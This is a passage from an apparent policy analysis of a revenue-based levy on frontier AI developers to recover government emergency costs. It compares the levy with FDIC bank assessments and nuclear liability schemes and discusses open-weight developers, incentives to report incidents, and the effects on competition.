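| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% | All of it |
| $16.7 billion (the 2023 bank rescue) | $8.35 billion | 7.7% | 6.2% | All of it, in about three and a half years |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $62.5 billion | 58% | 46% | $24.5 billion, or about 20% |
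| $16 trillion (Covid-19) | $8 trillion | 74 times revenue | 59 times revenue | $24.5 billion, or about 0.15% |

The levy could easily recover a cost of $1 billion. Recovering $16.7 billion within two years would take about 6% to 8% of the developers' revenue, which would be uncomfortable but probably possible for companies that can raise new money. The Treasury would have to lend the cash until the developers repaid it. At a rate of 4%, interest on $16.7 billion repaid under the cap would add about $1.5 billion, which the levy should also recover.

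No plausible levy on these companies could cover damage on the scale of Katrina within two years. Even if the levy had no cap, charging half their revenue would probably bankrupt them. The last two rows include losses that a government would not repay. But if the public share of the Covid-19 figure were as low as 1%, the capped levy would still cover only about 15% of that share.

Revenue also overstates how much these companies can afford. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic one of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Under the cap, OpenAI would owe about $1.75 billion a year, or 4% of its annualized third-quarter operating loss. Anthropic would owe about $3.1 billion, more than its entire annualized loss.

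Net profit would be a poor measure of what a company can pay. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Much of the loss probably came from a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. If Congress had limited the levy to a share of net profit, Anthropic would have owed nothing for that period, probably in large part because investors valued the company more highly.

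### Where the comparison with banks is weak

An AI levy would have perhaps five or ten payers, and an emergency could weaken all of them at once. By contrast, the FDIC could spread its 2023 assessment over 114 banking organisations, out of thousands of insured banks. If four AI developers shared a $16 billion bill equally and one failed, the other three would each owe $5.3 billion instead of $4 billion. Congress could prevent this by leaving the missing share with the Treasury, as the nuclear scheme does not make other operators cover one that fails to pay. A few large payers would also be much easier to bill and audit. But the levy would still raise least when the whole industry was in trouble.

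A failed bank's records show what it owed, but nobody can say exactly what an epidemic cost. The levy avoids much of this problem by recovering government spending rather than the value of the harm people suffered. Officials would still have to decide how much of the spending was due to AI. The FDIC used a fixed proportion to divide the loss from bank failures in 2023, and a similar rule might work for a damaged power station, where engineers can separate new damage from the effects of earlier neglect. It would be far less convincing for a disease that might have spread without AI.

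The 2023 bank rescue arguably protected the banks that paid for it, but hospital care after an AI-assisted attack mainly helps patients. Rival developers may even gain if the government suspends the responsible firm's model and its customers move to them. But they might lose business if a slow response led the government to suspend every frontier model. That possibility justifies charging them something, though the case depends on what the government would have done without a faster response.

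A better reply is that developers should pay because they profit from frontier AI, whether or not a particular response helped them. Nuclear operators and oil importers pay for accidents because they profit from activities that can cause them, and the Supreme Court has accepted similar reasoning for coal companies. This is a reasonable basis for a levy, but the FDIC instead charged banks for their benefit from the rescue.

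Bank supervisors receive detailed reports every quarter, while most AI developers have never published audited accounts. This gap is narrowing. Anthropic is now a public company, OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register. Even for banks, supervision did not prevent disputes over the levy base in 2023. The remaining difficulty is whether developers will have the money. Congress could borrow the nuclear industry's rule and require developers to prove every year that they could raise one year's maximum payment within three months.

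**Developers out of reach.** The FDIC could charge every bank it insured, but some AI developers are foreign, and some publish their models' parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. The FRONTIER Act would cover foreign companies that do business in the United States, though officials might struggle to collect from one with no American assets. A company that gave its weights away might have no AI revenue, so it would owe nothing under a levy based on that revenue, even if attackers had removed the model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make such a company liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after the release, but this would recover money only if a court could make the company pay.

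The levy could close part of the gap by charging American cloud companies that sell access to foreign models, much as the oil tax charged importers. No similar charge could reach a hospital or criminal group that ran a downloaded foreign model on its own machines. If investigators traced an emergency to such a model, billing American developers would be hard to justify, and it would probably be fairest to leave the cost with taxpayers.

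### Would developers report later or watch each other more closely?

A levy could give the firm at fault a reason to hide an incident. Suppose a response costs the government $3 billion. A developer that admits its model was responsible owes all of it. If nobody identifies the model, the industry shares the cost, and the same developer, with 36% of the levy base, owes about $1.1 billion. Keeping quiet would save it about $1.9 billion. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million a day per violation, so a month's delay on one violation would cost at most $30 million.

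Even without a levy, developers have reasons to delay reporting incidents, as OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government suggests. Congress could reduce the added incentive a levy creates by capping a developer's bill only if it reported the incident within a day. A developer that hid the incident would owe the full cost, much as the law on oil spills removes a spiller's liability limit for gross negligence. This would discourage developers from hiding incidents only if investigators were likely to find out, so developers would also need to keep records that outsiders could inspect.

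Having few payers makes the levy financially fragile, but it would also give AI developers more reason to monitor each other than nuclear operators have. The $5 million check that would save the owner of one reactor only about $1 million would save one of five equal developers $20 million, so that developer would gain even if it paid for the whole check itself.

In Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, firms respond by sharing tools that make models safer and by forming a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. The insurer could charge riskier members more. Friedman would also exempt safety agreements from competition law, so that developers could commit to common practices and outside audits without fear of prosecution.

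The amounts may be too small to change developers' behavior much. If there were a 1% chance each year of an emergency that used up the whole $24.5 billion cap, a developer with 36% of the base would have an expected cost of about $88 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue at OpenAI's third-quarter rate. Even if cooperation removed the risk completely, the saving would look small next to the reward for releasing a better model first. Uncapped shared residual liability would create a stronger incentive, but developers could not plan for the possible bill.

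Developers would also hesitate to show their research to competitors. The FRONTIER Act might offer a way around this by requiring very large developers to hire licensed independent verifiers, who would have access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Rivals that shared the cost of accidents would have a reason to pay for good verifiers and complain about lax ones, without seeing each other's secrets. This seems more promising than expecting competitors to police each other directly.

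### Would a levy protect the largest firms?

The deduction would leave new firms owing little under the illustrative levy, and the largest firms would pay nearly all of it. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its size thresholds. Ordinary developers may soon be able to afford training runs that only a few companies can afford now, so under a fixed threshold the Act would gradually apply to them too.

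The steps developers might take to reduce the shared risk pose a greater danger to competition. Suppose the largest firms used an exemption from competition law to agree on an audit that cost each developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a firm that earned $40 billion and 10% for one that earned $200 million. Cloud companies and customers might then refuse to deal with developers that had not passed the audit. Compulsory insurance could also shut out small firms if insurers knew too little to price each firm's risk and charged them all a high premium.

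Congress could limit the exemption to agreements that a regulator had approved and that any developer could join on fair terms. It could also make the cost of audits rise with a firm's size. Large firms would still have an advantage, since a firm with $40 billion of revenue can absorb almost any compliance cost more easily than a smaller one. But a levy whose base starts at $5 billion adds little to that advantage and is much less likely to keep out competitors than a flat fee or a compulsory insurance policy.
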